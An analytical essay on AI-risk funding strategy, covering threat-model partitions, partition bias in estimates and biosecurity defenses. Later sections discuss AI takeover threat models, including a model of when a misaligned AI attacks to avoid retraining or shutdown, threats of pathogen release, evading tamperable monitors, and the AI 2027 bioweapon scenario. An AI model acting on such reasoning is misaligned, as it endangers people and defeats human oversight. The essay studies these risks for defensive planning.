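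When one threat model dominates, targeted work seems to be the better choice, mainly because there is more of it to choose from and so more chances of finding an exceptional project. Suppose a funder has 100 targeted proposals and 10 robust ones, and their effects on the dominant threat follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, in which most proposals do little and a few do a great deal. If that is a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the expected effect of the best targeted proposal is about three times that of the best robust one. Breadth would make up for this only if the dominant threat model held less than about a third of the risk, in which case it would hardly be dominant.

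But an exceptional project may happen to be robust, and then the funder should choose it almost regardless of *s*. Funders also see estimates rather than true effects, and the highest of 100 estimates is often too high. This is a reason to discount the apparent winner, as a funder using Karnofsky's cluster thinking would. A threefold advantage on paper may be much smaller once the funder has checked it.

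### Uncertainty about the dominant share

A funder may estimate that misalignment accounts for 90 percent of the risk but be unsure of the figure. That uncertainty alone doesn't strengthen the case for the robust measure. If the total risk is fixed and misalignment's share *s* is equally likely to be 80 or 100 percent, the average is still 90 percent, so the break-even ratio is still 1.1.

Uncertainty favors robust measures when the funder takes seriously a view on which some other threat dominates. Suppose two equally credible views agree on the total risk, but one attributes 90 percent of it to misalignment and the other 10 percent. Averaging the two views puts misalignment at 50 percent of the risk, which raises the break-even ratio from 1.1 under the first view to 2. A robust measure that looked clearly inferior to a funder confident in the first view may then be the best choice.

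But the views rarely agree on the total risk, so the funder has to average the risks rather than the shares. Suppose the total risk is 30 percent on the first view, with 27 points from misalignment, and 3 percent on the second, with 0.3 points from misalignment. Averaging gives 13.65 points of misalignment risk out of 16.5, so *s* is 83 percent and the break-even ratio is only 1.2. The more alarmed view counts for more because more is at stake if it is right. This weakens a common argument for robust measures, that half of informed people disagree about the dominant threat. If those people also think the total risk is small, their disagreement lowers *s* much less than a head count suggests.

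The funder also has to decide how far to move toward other people's views. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that when experts keep disagreeing about when advanced AI will arrive, most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than pick a side. The same reasoning probably applies to *s*. A funder who deferred to the experts in the Delphi study described in the first section would not put any threat model anywhere near 90 percent. But the study set its threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction, so a funder concerned with extinction could reasonably give less weight to its averages.

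### Risks that move in opposite directions

Some threats may be largest where others are smallest. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that this is true of AI takeover and biological weapons. AI speeds up science, which brings humanity closer to knowing how to make a pathogen that could kill everyone, even if AI models refuse to help. According to the post, this danger ends only when a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) controls what people can do with biology. Reaching that point quickly would shorten the period of biological danger but raise the risk of takeover, because it would leave little time to make sure the superintelligence has the right goals.

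Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, with these illustrative risks:

| | Takeover risk | Biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 40% | 1% |
| Slow progress | 10% | 5% |
| Average | 25% | 3% |

Takeover accounts for 25 of the 28 points, or 89 percent, so the break-even ratio is 1.1. If the biological figures swapped places, so that both risks were high together, the averages and the ratio would stay the same. A negative correlation makes the results of a mixed set of grants steadier, but that doesn't matter to a funder who only wants the lowest expected risk. The correlation still matters slightly because the risks overlap less when they don't peak together.

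Considering other threat models matters more for measures that change the speed of AI progress. In this example, moving from fast to slow progress removes 30 points of takeover risk but adds 4 points of biological risk, so judging a slowdown only by its effect on takeover overstates its value. Biological defenses also become more valuable if the slowdown works, because halving the biological risk removes 0.5 points under fast progress and 2.5 points under slow progress. The best reason to combine the two measures is therefore that each does more good when the other is in place, rather than a general preference for hedging.

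Readers raised several objections to the argument in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*. One said the post assumes that AI will accelerate biological research but not the means of managing it. Another thought developers could steer AI toward monitoring and defense, which might provide a lot of extra time. A third guessed that states with modest budgets have been able to engineer an extinction-level pathogen for decades but have had no reason to want one. If so, some of the biological risk exists regardless of AI, and the correlation is weaker. The post claims only that squeezing a century of biology into a decade would raise the danger per year, and leaves open whether it would raise the total danger.

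Risks can also be positively correlated, since one disaster may make another more likely, but Ord doubts that this adds much. Two independent events with a 1 percent chance each have a one in 10,000 chance of both happening, so double catastrophes matter only if the events are strongly connected. He thinks a stress such as climate change could do more by raising the largest risks, from AI or engineered pandemics, by perhaps a tenth. This is again a reason to judge robust measures by their effect on the dominant risk.

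### Preparing for the worst case

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, doubts that marginal effort should aim for success even in the worst case, which people sometimes give as a reason for robust measures. In the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he separates the "problem profile", meaning how hard alignment turns out to be, from how competently civilization responds. People can't choose the problem profile, which includes, for example, whether training tends to produce AI systems that scheme against their developers. The chance of failure depends on how likely each profile is and how well people would cope with it, so Carlsmith wants marginal effort to go wherever it improves competence most in expectation. He writes that robustness even to the worst settings of every technical parameter may be very hard to achieve and "not the best target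 for marginal resources".

Suppose alignment has a 60 percent chance of being moderately hard and a 10 percent chance of being extremely hard. One program raises the chance of success in the moderate case by 5 points, which adds 3 points to the overall chance of success. Another raises the chance of success in the extreme case from zero to 20 percent, which adds 2 points overall. The first program is therefore the better choice, even though the second helps more in the worst case. If the extreme case had a probability of 30 percent, the second program would add 6 points and would be the better choice.

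Carlsmith thinks the extreme case of alignment difficulty is disturbingly plausible and that improving the odds there is well worth the effort. He objects to plans that amount to dying if the problem turns out to be hard. The same expected-value reasoning applies to choosing between threat models. A measure doesn't deserve money merely because it would still help if the least likely threat turned out to be the real one, though a maximin rule would reward it for that.

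His essay also suggests a kind of robust measure that the break-even rule favors. He wants societies to get better at judging how dangerous an AI system is and at holding back from building systems they can't make safe. He is thinking mainly of loss of control, but notes that the model extends in principle to other risks that grow with AI capabilities. If such a measure works as well against the dominant threat as a targeted one does, *t/r* is 1. Whenever there is any other risk, 1/*s* is greater than 1, so the rule favors the robust measure however large *s* is.

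### One donor and a whole field

A small donor choosing between two uses of the next dollar can give everything to the better one. Splitting a $1 million gift between AI and biology doesn't help if the first half million barely changes the returns in either field, because the second half million will still do more good in the field that was better to begin with. Some donors split their gifts anyway to be sure of doing some good, but this protects their own record more than it reduces the risk.

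A whole field needs to diversify. On the doubling model, with equal tractability, it should divide its money in proportion to the size of the risks. If the risk is 30 percent from AI and 3 percent from biology, about 91 percent of the money should go to AI and 9 percent to biology. A small donor who accepts these numbers should give everything to biology if the field spends 95 percent on AI, and everything to AI if the field spends 80 percent on it. Two donors with the same beliefs can therefore be right to give to different causes if the field's spending changed between their gifts.

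Donors who consider only the size of each risk will give too much to the largest one. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, tend to crowd around the most important problem like "five-year-olds herding to a soccer ball". He thought they remembered importance but forgot tractability, and guessed that they should spread out more. He acknowledged that he didn't have much visibility into AI work, and that it was probably more tractable than it had been ten years earlier.

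Unlike a small donor, a grantmaker with hundreds of millions of dollars can fill a field's funding needs by itself, so it has to divide its money as the whole field does. A robust measure can be worth funding once the best targeted projects are funded. For individuals choosing a career, skills can matter more than these considerations. Snyder-Beattie was looking for experts in manufacturing and logistics, who might contribute far more in biosecurity than as beginners in machine learning.

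## How the division into threat models changes the answer

Whether a measure helps under most threat models depends on how people divide AI risk into threat models. One division is misuse, misalignment and structural risk. Other divisions are just as reasonable, and a measure can look robust under one and narrow under another.

Suppose biosecurity limits the damage from an engineered pandemic whether a person or an AI system starts it, but does nothing about structural risk. If the threat models are misuse, misalignment and structural risk, biosecurity helps under two of three, or 67 percent. Splitting misuse into lone actors, terrorist groups and states, which have very different resources and motives, raises the score to four of five, or 80 percent. Keeping misuse whole and splitting structural risk into nuclear instability, concentration of power and races between developers gives two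 of five, or 40 percent. In each case, the same grant would buy the same masks and air filters and save the same number of people.

Both colleagues have good reasons, and either could divide their category further. Biosecurity would help under 19 of 20 threat models if misuse were split into 18 kinds, but under two of 20 if structural risk were split into 18 kinds instead.

The rules for choosing without probabilities have the same weakness. In the earlier example with three grants, the robust measure yielded 3 under every threat model, which made it the maximin choice. Suppose its 3 under misuse is an average of 6 against pathogens and 0 against cyberattacks. If the funder lists these separately, the measure's worst case is 0, no better than alignment research's. Splitting a threat model can never raise a measure's worst case, because an average is never lower than its lowest part. For a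 similar reason, splitting can never reduce a measure's largest regret.

### Dividing by cause, actor, route or outcome

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects existing lists of AI risks into a database, which by March 2026 held 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Its Causal Taxonomy sorts the entries by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release. Its Domain Taxonomy sorts them by the kind of hazard or harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average document covers only eight of these subdomains.

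Biosecurity does very well under the Causal Taxonomy because it helps whether a human or an AI causes the harm, and whether or not the harm is intentional. A person can release an engineered virus on purpose or by accident, and so could an AI system that runs a laboratory. Under the Domain Taxonomy, biosecurity clearly helps with three of the 24 subdomains: weapons and cyberattacks, AI systems pursuing their own goals, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

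| Division by | Threat models | Biosecurity helps under |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Human or AI system, intentional or unintentional | 4 of 4 |
| Actor | Lone actors, terrorist groups, companies, states, AI systems | 4 of 5 |
| Attack route | Pathogens, cyberattacks, military force, mass manipulation | 1 of 4 |
| Outcome | The 24 subdomains of the Domain Taxonomy | 3 of 24 |

The high scores in the first two rows don't mean much, because an intentional act by an AI system could take many forms, and biosecurity is counted as helping against all of them if even one involves a virus.

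For a funder, the most useful division is probably one in which a measure has about the same effect throughout each threat model. Dividing by attack route does this for biosecurity, since an air filter works on a virus no matter who released it, but it also hides the possibility that a blocked attacker will try another route. For decisions about who should have access to AI models, dividing by actor works better. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, uses biological weapons as an example. Releasing a model openly looks dangerous if the threat is terrorists, but it might be better if the threat is states, since they will have capable models anyway and open release helps the defenders.

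The talk proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems act as agents, people will misuse them by giving them tasks to carry out on their own, and what follows may look the same as if the AI systems had started it. The speaker suggests thinking about "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AI systems, ranging from small to very large, that try to grab power illegitimately. It often wouldn't matter whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge.

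Others object to the usual categories for different reasons. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines AI systems that plan business strategy profitably for the companies using them, but gradually gather resources and influence for their own ends. The companies get what they want, at the expense of people far away or in the future. She finds the categories less helpful for specific scenarios like this one. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* goes further and calls the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, like climate change. On this view, even the standard stories about runaway AI depend on races between developers and on teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. Someone who accepts this would probably move most of the misalignment column to structural risk, and could then see alignment research as the narrow option.

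### People drift toward equal shares

The division also affects the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, studied a common procedure in which an analyst lists events that exclude one another and cover every possibility, and someone then judges how likely each one is. The answers shifted toward equal probabilities for whatever events the analyst had listed, an effect known as partition dependence. Fox and Clemen think that people typically start by giving every listed event the same probability, which they call an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, the bias appeared with both discrete events and continuous quantities. It shrank when people knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

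Wording alone can produce the effect. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated this and several related experiments with 603 Americans. The median answer to the Sunday question was about 24 percent with the first wording and 15 percent with the second. For a question about a job applicant's chances, the medians were 70 and 50 percent. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original work, one question showed no clear difference, and the wording didn't change which of two options people chose when a reward depended on it.

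The effect can be much larger when people divide money. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, asked 121 people, mostly students at an American college, to divide a hypothetical financial aid budget among six income brackets. For one group, five of the brackets were below $75,000 a year, and for the other only one was. The first group gave 94.7 percent of the money to households below $75,000, and the second gave them 49.4 percent. An even split across brackets would have given these households 83 and 17 percent, so both groups favored poorer families, but the choice of brackets still changed their share by 45 percentage points. The researchers repeated the experiment with 98 other people, who saw both sets of brackets and knew that the last digit of their student number decided which set they would use. The results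 were similar, at 93.0 and 51.7 percent.

Xing and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Fox, Ratner and Lieb that is closer to a funder's problem. People divided hypothetical donations among one international charity and four local ones. The international charity got 21 percent when all five appeared as separate options and 55 percent when the local charities appeared together under one heading.

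These gifts were hypothetical, and not every experiment of this kind holds up. Xing and colleagues note that three attempts to replicate a study of people choosing candy from bowls found no effect. But real stakes don't always remove the bias. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) found it in experimental markets on basketball and football results, and signs of it in prediction markets for economic statistics and in horse racing. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the racing data covered 6.3 million starts, and bettors rated long shots' chances higher when fewer horses were running. Estimates of AI catastrophe are probably more vulnerable than bets on horses, because the bias shrinks with knowledge and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from.

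The average answers in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* were close to an even split among the options. An even split among its five scenarios and the "other" option would have given each 16.7 percent, and the mean answers for the five scenarios all fell between 15 and 18 percent. The median respondent gave the three scenarios involving misaligned AI systems 50 percent in total, exactly what an even split would give. However, individual respondents' answers were far from even. Most thought at least one scenario quite unlikely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, so the similar averages may come from strong opinions that cancel out. A proper test of whether the division affects the answers would split a panel at random and ask each half about the same risks, divided differently.

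### Two threat models under one name

Dividing risks into threat models can also distort estimates of how much a measure helps. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that "misuse" covers two threat models that need different remedies. In one, weak actors gain the ability to do enormous harm. His example is terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make without AI. In the other, people who are already powerful gain far more power over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to seize total control, or the chief executive of an AI company might try to become a dictator.

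Developers can reduce misuse by outsiders by training models to refuse dangerous requests, or by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. These measures do little about the people who control the model, who can use a version that doesn't refuse. Better computer security would stop a foreign state from stealing the model, but not abuse by people with permission to use it. Shlegeris suggests transparency, so that a small group can't plot in secret, and protections against insiders. He worries that companies defend their work on misuse by pointing to terrorists, because that work is easy to justify, and then take credit for dealing with misuse in general. This would probably lead to too much spending on misuse by terrorists, the less worrying problem, and too little on preventing the concentration of power.

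Suppose misuse accounts for 30 percent of the total risk, with 10 points from outsiders and 20 from people in control. Safeguards halve the risk from outsiders and do nothing about the rest, so they remove 5 points. A funder who has terrorists in mind and assumes they halve all misuse risk will estimate that they remove 15.

One reader replied that refusals offer some protection against insiders. A chief executive who wanted help with a coup would need a version of the model without refusals, and a company can control who gets access to that. If the ordinary version were easy to trick, that control would offer much less protection. This seems right for flagrant plots, but the same reader thought refusals almost useless against the normal conduct of people in power, such as stepping up surveillance of dissidents. Another reader pointed out that a government could take over an AI company, and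 then most protections against insiders wouldn't apply. In the example, the figure for people in control should perhaps be slightly above zero, but the credited 15 points would still be far too high.

### Adding up probability times effect

The remedy is to stop counting threat models and go back to expected value. If $p_i$ is the share of the total risk that comes from threat model $i$, and $e_i$ is the fraction of that risk which the measure removes, the measure removes this fraction of the total:

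$$V=\sum_i p_i e_i$$

Splitting a threat model doesn't change the total if the estimates are consistent. The shares of the parts have to add up to the share of the whole, and the effect on the whole has to be the average of the effects on the parts, weighted by their shares:

$$p_i=\sum_k p_{ik},\qquad e_i=\sum_k \frac{p_{ik}}{p_i}\,e_{ik}\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_i e_i=\sum_k p_{ik}e_{ik}$$

Suppose misalignment accounts for 60 percent of the risk, misuse for 30 and structural risk for 10. Biosecurity cuts the risk from misalignment by 10 percent and the risk from misuse by 30 percent, so it removes 6 + 9 = 15 percent of the total. If we split misuse into lone actors, terrorist groups and states, each with 10 percent of the total risk, and biosecurity cuts these risks by 50, 30 and 10 percent respectively, it still removes 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 points of misuse risk. Biosecurity doesn't reduce structural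 risk, so splitting that category doesn't change the total either. An alignment project that cuts the risk from misalignment by 30 percent removes 18 percent of the total however we divide the risk, so it is the better grant.

Counting threat models is a special case of this sum in which every threat model has the same probability and every effect is all or nothing. That probability depends on how people divide up the threat models, as it does when they count futures.

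The sum can also include a measure's harms as negative effects, which a count of the threat models under which it helps would leave out. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) divides AI risk into the ways the transition to advanced AI could go badly, because a measure that mitigates one scenario may amplify another. Restricting access to models, for example, might reduce some risks but increase the concentration of power.

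People's estimates are rarely consistent. Suppose the funder's stated probabilities lie halfway between what the evidence supports and an equal share for each threat model on the list. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a paper on reducing partition dependence, starts from a similar model, which adds a person's support for an event to a prior belief. The weight of one half is only an illustration.

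| Partition | Biosecurity helps under | Biosecurity removes (consistent) | Alignment project removes (consistent) | Biosecurity removes (halfway to equal) | Alignment project removes (halfway to equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threat models | 2 of 3 | 15% | 18% | 14.2% | 14.0% |
| Misuse split into three | 4 of 5 | 15% | 18% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| Structural risk split into three | 2 of 5 | 15% | 18% | 11.5% | 12.0% |

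The funder now thinks the grants are about equal under the first partition, clearly prefers biosecurity under the second, and slightly prefers the alignment project under the third. Using the correct formula doesn't prevent these differences, because the error is already in the probabilities.

A funder comparing two grants can check whether the division into threat models affects the result by making the estimates twice, with different divisions, and comparing the totals. If the totals for the same grant differ by more than the gap between the two grants, the estimates aren't good enough to choose between them. The check takes little work, but it doesn't show which set of estimates is closer to the truth.

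The check doesn't settle disputes about probabilities either. Two people with consistent estimates will each get the same answer under every partition, but one person's answer will still differ from the other's if their probabilities differ. Published lists of risks can't supply these probabilities. Slattery and colleagues didn't record the likelihood or severity of each risk, and their subdomains overlap by design, so adding them up would count some catastrophes twice. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the estimates already quoted for five of the 24 risks add up to about 94 percent, so they are unlikely to be shares of a single total.

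### Who gains from which partition

Because the probabilities are in dispute, the way threats are divided can determine which work gets funded. Anyone proposing a measure gains from dividing the threats it addresses finely and grouping all others broadly. Biosecurity groups do better when funders distinguish lone actors from terrorists and states, and people who work on treaties and competition law do better when funders distinguish several kinds of structural risk. If Shlegeris is right, AI companies gain from treating misuse as a single category, because their safeguards then seem to cover abuse of power by the companies themselves.

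Merging threat models can also change whether an intervention counts as robust. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* points out that systems for monitoring users overlap heavily with systems for monitoring AI models. Under the usual division, such a system helps against both misuse and misalignment, so it counts as robust. If the funder merges these two threat models, as the talk recommends, the same system addresses only one and counts as targeted.

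The division may also favor one political party. The speaker suspects that Democrats worry more about small actors getting hold of AI, and Republicans more about large ones controlling it. If so, a partition that lists many small actors and one large one would favor Democrats' policies before anyone had discussed probabilities. The speaker wants a frame that covers both concerns, partly to keep people in AI safety from splitting into two camps.

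This can happen without bad faith, because specialists see more distinctions in their own field than in other people's. A biologist, for example, may think of lone actors and states as separate problems while treating "structural risk" as a single item. A funder can reduce this bias by fixing the partition before inviting proposals, or by asking applicants to estimate their measure's effect under a rival's partition.

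## Biosecurity: what it protects against under each threat model

Biosecurity is the standard example of a robust intervention because an airborne pathogen has to reach people's lungs to hurt them. A good mask or air filter blocks that path whether the pathogen came from a terrorist, a state, an AI system or nature. It also works before anyone has identified the pathogen, unlike a vaccine that targets one disease. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) looks for such measures to prepare civilians, because advances in biology may remove barriers that now keep attackers from engineering pathogens.

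But biosecurity also includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and training chatbots to refuse questions about weapons. The value of these measures depends much more on who the attacker is than the value of masks and filters does.

### The four pillars

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose case for working on biology rather than AI came up earlier, told 80,000 Hours that his team's plan has four parts: protective equipment, protected buildings, detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. He thinks only medical countermeasures would get people out of a really bad pandemic, so the other three parts are meant to keep society running until they are ready.

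The main equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable silicone mask. By his figures, it keeps for 20 years in storage, one set of filters lasts six months, and it removes 99 percent of particles from the air, a protection factor of 100. Some models also filter exhaled air. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear these, the healthy one inhales 100 × 100 = 10,000 times fewer particles, which he thinks would stop even measles. The mask fits about 90 percent of faces without training, but beards are a problem, and it makes talking harder and gets damp inside.

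Those factors apply only while the mask is on. If a mask has a protection factor of 100, taking it off for 1 percent of the time someone is exposed roughly doubles what they inhale, which halves the factor to about 50. People have to eat and sleep, so they also need buildings with clean air. Snyder-Beattie's emergency option is a vapor of propylene glycol or triethylene glycol, chemicals found in theatrical fog. The vapor dries out pathogens and disrupts their membranes. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found that it cut airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000. He expects a factor of only about 30 in real buildings, because air keeps moving in and out. American industry already makes enough triethylene glycol to treat most industrial floor space and many homes around the clock. But nobody has worked out how people would use it in an emergency, and he wants more research on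 the effects of breathing it for long periods.

People need detection to know when to put on masks. HIV spread for more than 50 years before anyone discovered it, and an airborne virus that killed as slowly could infect most of the world before any government opened its stockpile.

Wiblin, the interviewer, paid about $50 each for respirators like these. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that the price can come down to $10, or 50 cents per person per year over the 20 years. At that price, one for each of about 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year. He says the US spends about $10 billion a year on missile defense. Respirators for 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million, which a group of philanthropists could pay. The stockpile would probably be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. He says the Center for Global Development estimates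 about a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years.

### Cheaper to attack, but possible to stop

Snyder-Beattie distinguishes two possible meanings of the common claim that biology favors the attacker. One is that attack is cheaper than defense. After September 11, 2001, the US government spent over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population, whereas one researcher made horsepox, a similar virus, for about $100,000. The ratio is 10,000 to 1, or 1,000 to 1 if an attacker needs ten times as much money to acquire expertise and evade DNA screening.

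The other is that attack succeeds however much the defender spends. He thinks this was true of nuclear weapons before missile defense but isn't true of pathogens. If an attacker can release anything onto one person in a box, the defender probably can't save that person. But if ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only the first, the defender can wall off the other nine. Pathogens are too small to force their way through walls and good filters, and heat and ultraviolet light destroy them.

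Vaccines have a bad cost ratio partly because each one covers a single pathogen or family, so an attacker can make the defender pay again by choosing another. Respirators for all Americans would cost about as much as vaccine stockpiles against three pathogens, and they would also work against a fourth pathogen. Their disadvantage compared with vaccines is that people have to keep wearing them. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post on RAND research, reports the team's conclusion that offense currently has a distinct advantage in biology. Defenders are ahead only in access to tools and knowledge, and that lead may not last. An offensive advantage is compatible with Snyder-Beattie's view, since a defense can cost far more than the attack and still be worth buying.

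Physical defenses are weakest against mirror bacteria, which nobody has made but which would be among the worst things an attacker could release. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, so immune systems might not recognize them, and they could persist in soil, plants and animals. Snyder-Beattie sees a decent chance that a protection factor of 100 would keep people alive, but he doesn't know how much of the bacteria the air would contain. He estimates that the entire US output of antibiotics would cover only about a tenth of Americans. RAND's *Mirror Life* treats prevention as the only reliable defense.

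### Misuse: how much AI helps an attacker

For years the main reassurance about biological terrorism was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. The Virology Capabilities Test measures part of this knowledge with questions about why an experiment went wrong. Richard Moulange, then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Wiblin in January 2026 that expert virologists scored 22 percent on questions from their own specialties and teams of experts about 40 percent. The best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45 percent. The test can't measure manual skill, such as how well someone handles a pipette.

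Moulange thinks AI mostly helps people with moderate skill, since complete beginners fail even with good advice and the most capable groups need none. Most studies of novices have found little benefit. In Anthropic's tests of people with PhDs in biology, Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped little with weapons-relevant tasks, Claude 4 Opus helped meaningfully, and Claude 4.5 Opus helped almost enough to reach the threshold the company had set as critical. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models can already guide motivated users to develop such weapons. Stronger models now exist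 than those Anthropic tested, so its results probably understate the help now available.

These studies mostly measure answers and plans. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biology, calls information "one small step" on a long path. An attacker still has to get materials, make and test the pathogen, turn it into a weapon and release it, and researchers find it very hard to test how much AI helps with the whole process. Her team also found that it was trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models are about as capable as the leading closed ones.

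Few people who could carry out a biological attack seem to want to. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the US produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. That record is less reassuring if AI gives many more people the skill to attack. If, for illustration, one skilled person in 250,000 would ever attack, 50 million skilled people would include 200 attackers. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* takes a middle position, that AI tools let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent new ones from scratch. Guerra says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that AI hasn't yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Moulange puts the chance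 of an AI-enabled viral pandemic at 1 to 2 percent for 2026 and expects it to rise.

### RAND's nine mitigations

RAND (August 2026) proposed nine layered mitigations, since a determined attacker can get around any single one. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example through safeguards on open models and controlled access to sensitive systems. One expands the screening of customers and orders for biological materials. Two detect misuse by monitoring AI model use in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. The last three deter attacks through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks. Guerra explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that the team concentrated on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19.

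A lone attacker with little money may give up if they can't get materials or information. A state can get both, so RAND proposes convincing it that an attack would cost too much or probably fail. Shared warnings matter because an attacker may split the work among several providers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* lists probing different models, querying several DNA suppliers and buying from separate vendors as signals that are ambiguous individually but suspicious together. A workshop summarized by CGSR, a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached a similar view of states (CGSR, 2026). Most of the technology for deterrence and defense now exists, but nobody has combined it into one system.

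Timing and coordination are the main weaknesses. RAND expects some of the safeguards to take years to build, and several to lose effectiveness if the US acts alone. DNA screening may not need the same coordination, since Moulange's think tank found that mandatory screening would pass a cost-benefit test even if only the UK required it.

Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND center behind the work, calls the strategy "robust across a range of future possibilities". The possibilities RAND examined are mostly different human attackers, so the strategy is robust across kinds of misuse. Far fewer of the nine mitigations would clearly help if the attacker were a misaligned AI system. Restricting information does little against a system that already has it, and attribution may not deter one that expects to win. Monitoring model use could catch such a system if it can't tamper with the monitor. The mitigations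 that carry over best are screening, because the AI system would still need physical DNA, and early warning and rapid response, because they act on the disease itself.

### Misalignment: making an attack unattractive

An AI system trying to take power might use a pathogen because it can't catch the disease itself, or it might only threaten to release one to stop people from shutting it down. Snyder-Beattie suggests that defenses against disease would make this less attractive to future AI systems, because an attack would be more likely to fail. He calls this deterrence by denial.

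A simple model shows when this could work. Suppose the AI system values a successful takeover at $W$, a failed one at $L$ and carrying on as before at $C$, and has no better route to power. It attacks only if its chance of success is higher than

$$p^*=\frac{C-L}{W-L}$$

If $W$ is 100, $L$ is 0 and $C$ is 30, the system attacks when its chance of success is above 30 percent. Defenses that cut that chance from 40 to 20 percent prevent the attack. If they cut it from 90 to 60 percent, the system still attacks but is less likely to succeed. If they cut it from 20 to 10 percent, they change nothing, because the system wouldn't have attacked anyway.

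The threshold falls if the system expects its developers to retrain or replace it. With $C$ at 5, it would attack at any chance of success above 5 percent, and few defenses could guarantee a lower chance than that. Deterrence by denial therefore works best on an AI system that already has a lot to lose. Snyder-Beattie himself worries about a system that would gamble on crippling humanity and then rebuilding.

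Some people who focus on misalignment expect defenses to make no difference because a superintelligent AI would find a way around them. Wiblin replies that this assumes AI capabilities explode within weeks. If they grow gradually, a rogue system will be only somewhat ahead of the people and other AI systems opposing it, and each added obstacle makes an attack less likely to succeed. Moulange thinks the physical steps matter even in a fast takeoff, since the system would still need DNA, laboratories and people to work in them. He adds that it might manipulate scientists into helping. Many people in the Soviet weapons program, for example, believed they were working on vaccines.

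In the worked example on dividing up risks, biosecurity cut misalignment risk by 10 percent. That would be right if, for instance, a fifth of the risk involved biological attacks and defenses halved that part. Nobody has good evidence for either number, and the reduction would be smaller if an AI system could switch to another method of attack.

### The argument over AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. It lets them infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, published a response in July 2025.

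Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument and objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. He roughly estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, prompt warnings that tell infected people to quarantine by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and his range is 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so a factor of 18 would just about stop it, but a factor of 10 wouldn't. People infected directly in the first release would still fall ill.

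Real-time sequencing of genetic material in the environment would also make it hard for a new pathogen to spread unnoticed. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He doesn't expect humans to win cleanly, but he thinks a high chance that the attack would partly fail would be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, which is the case where $C$ is large.

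He sets three preconditions. Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities that run physical security, be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, or control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He also admits that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks neither could produce such a sudden, clean victory.

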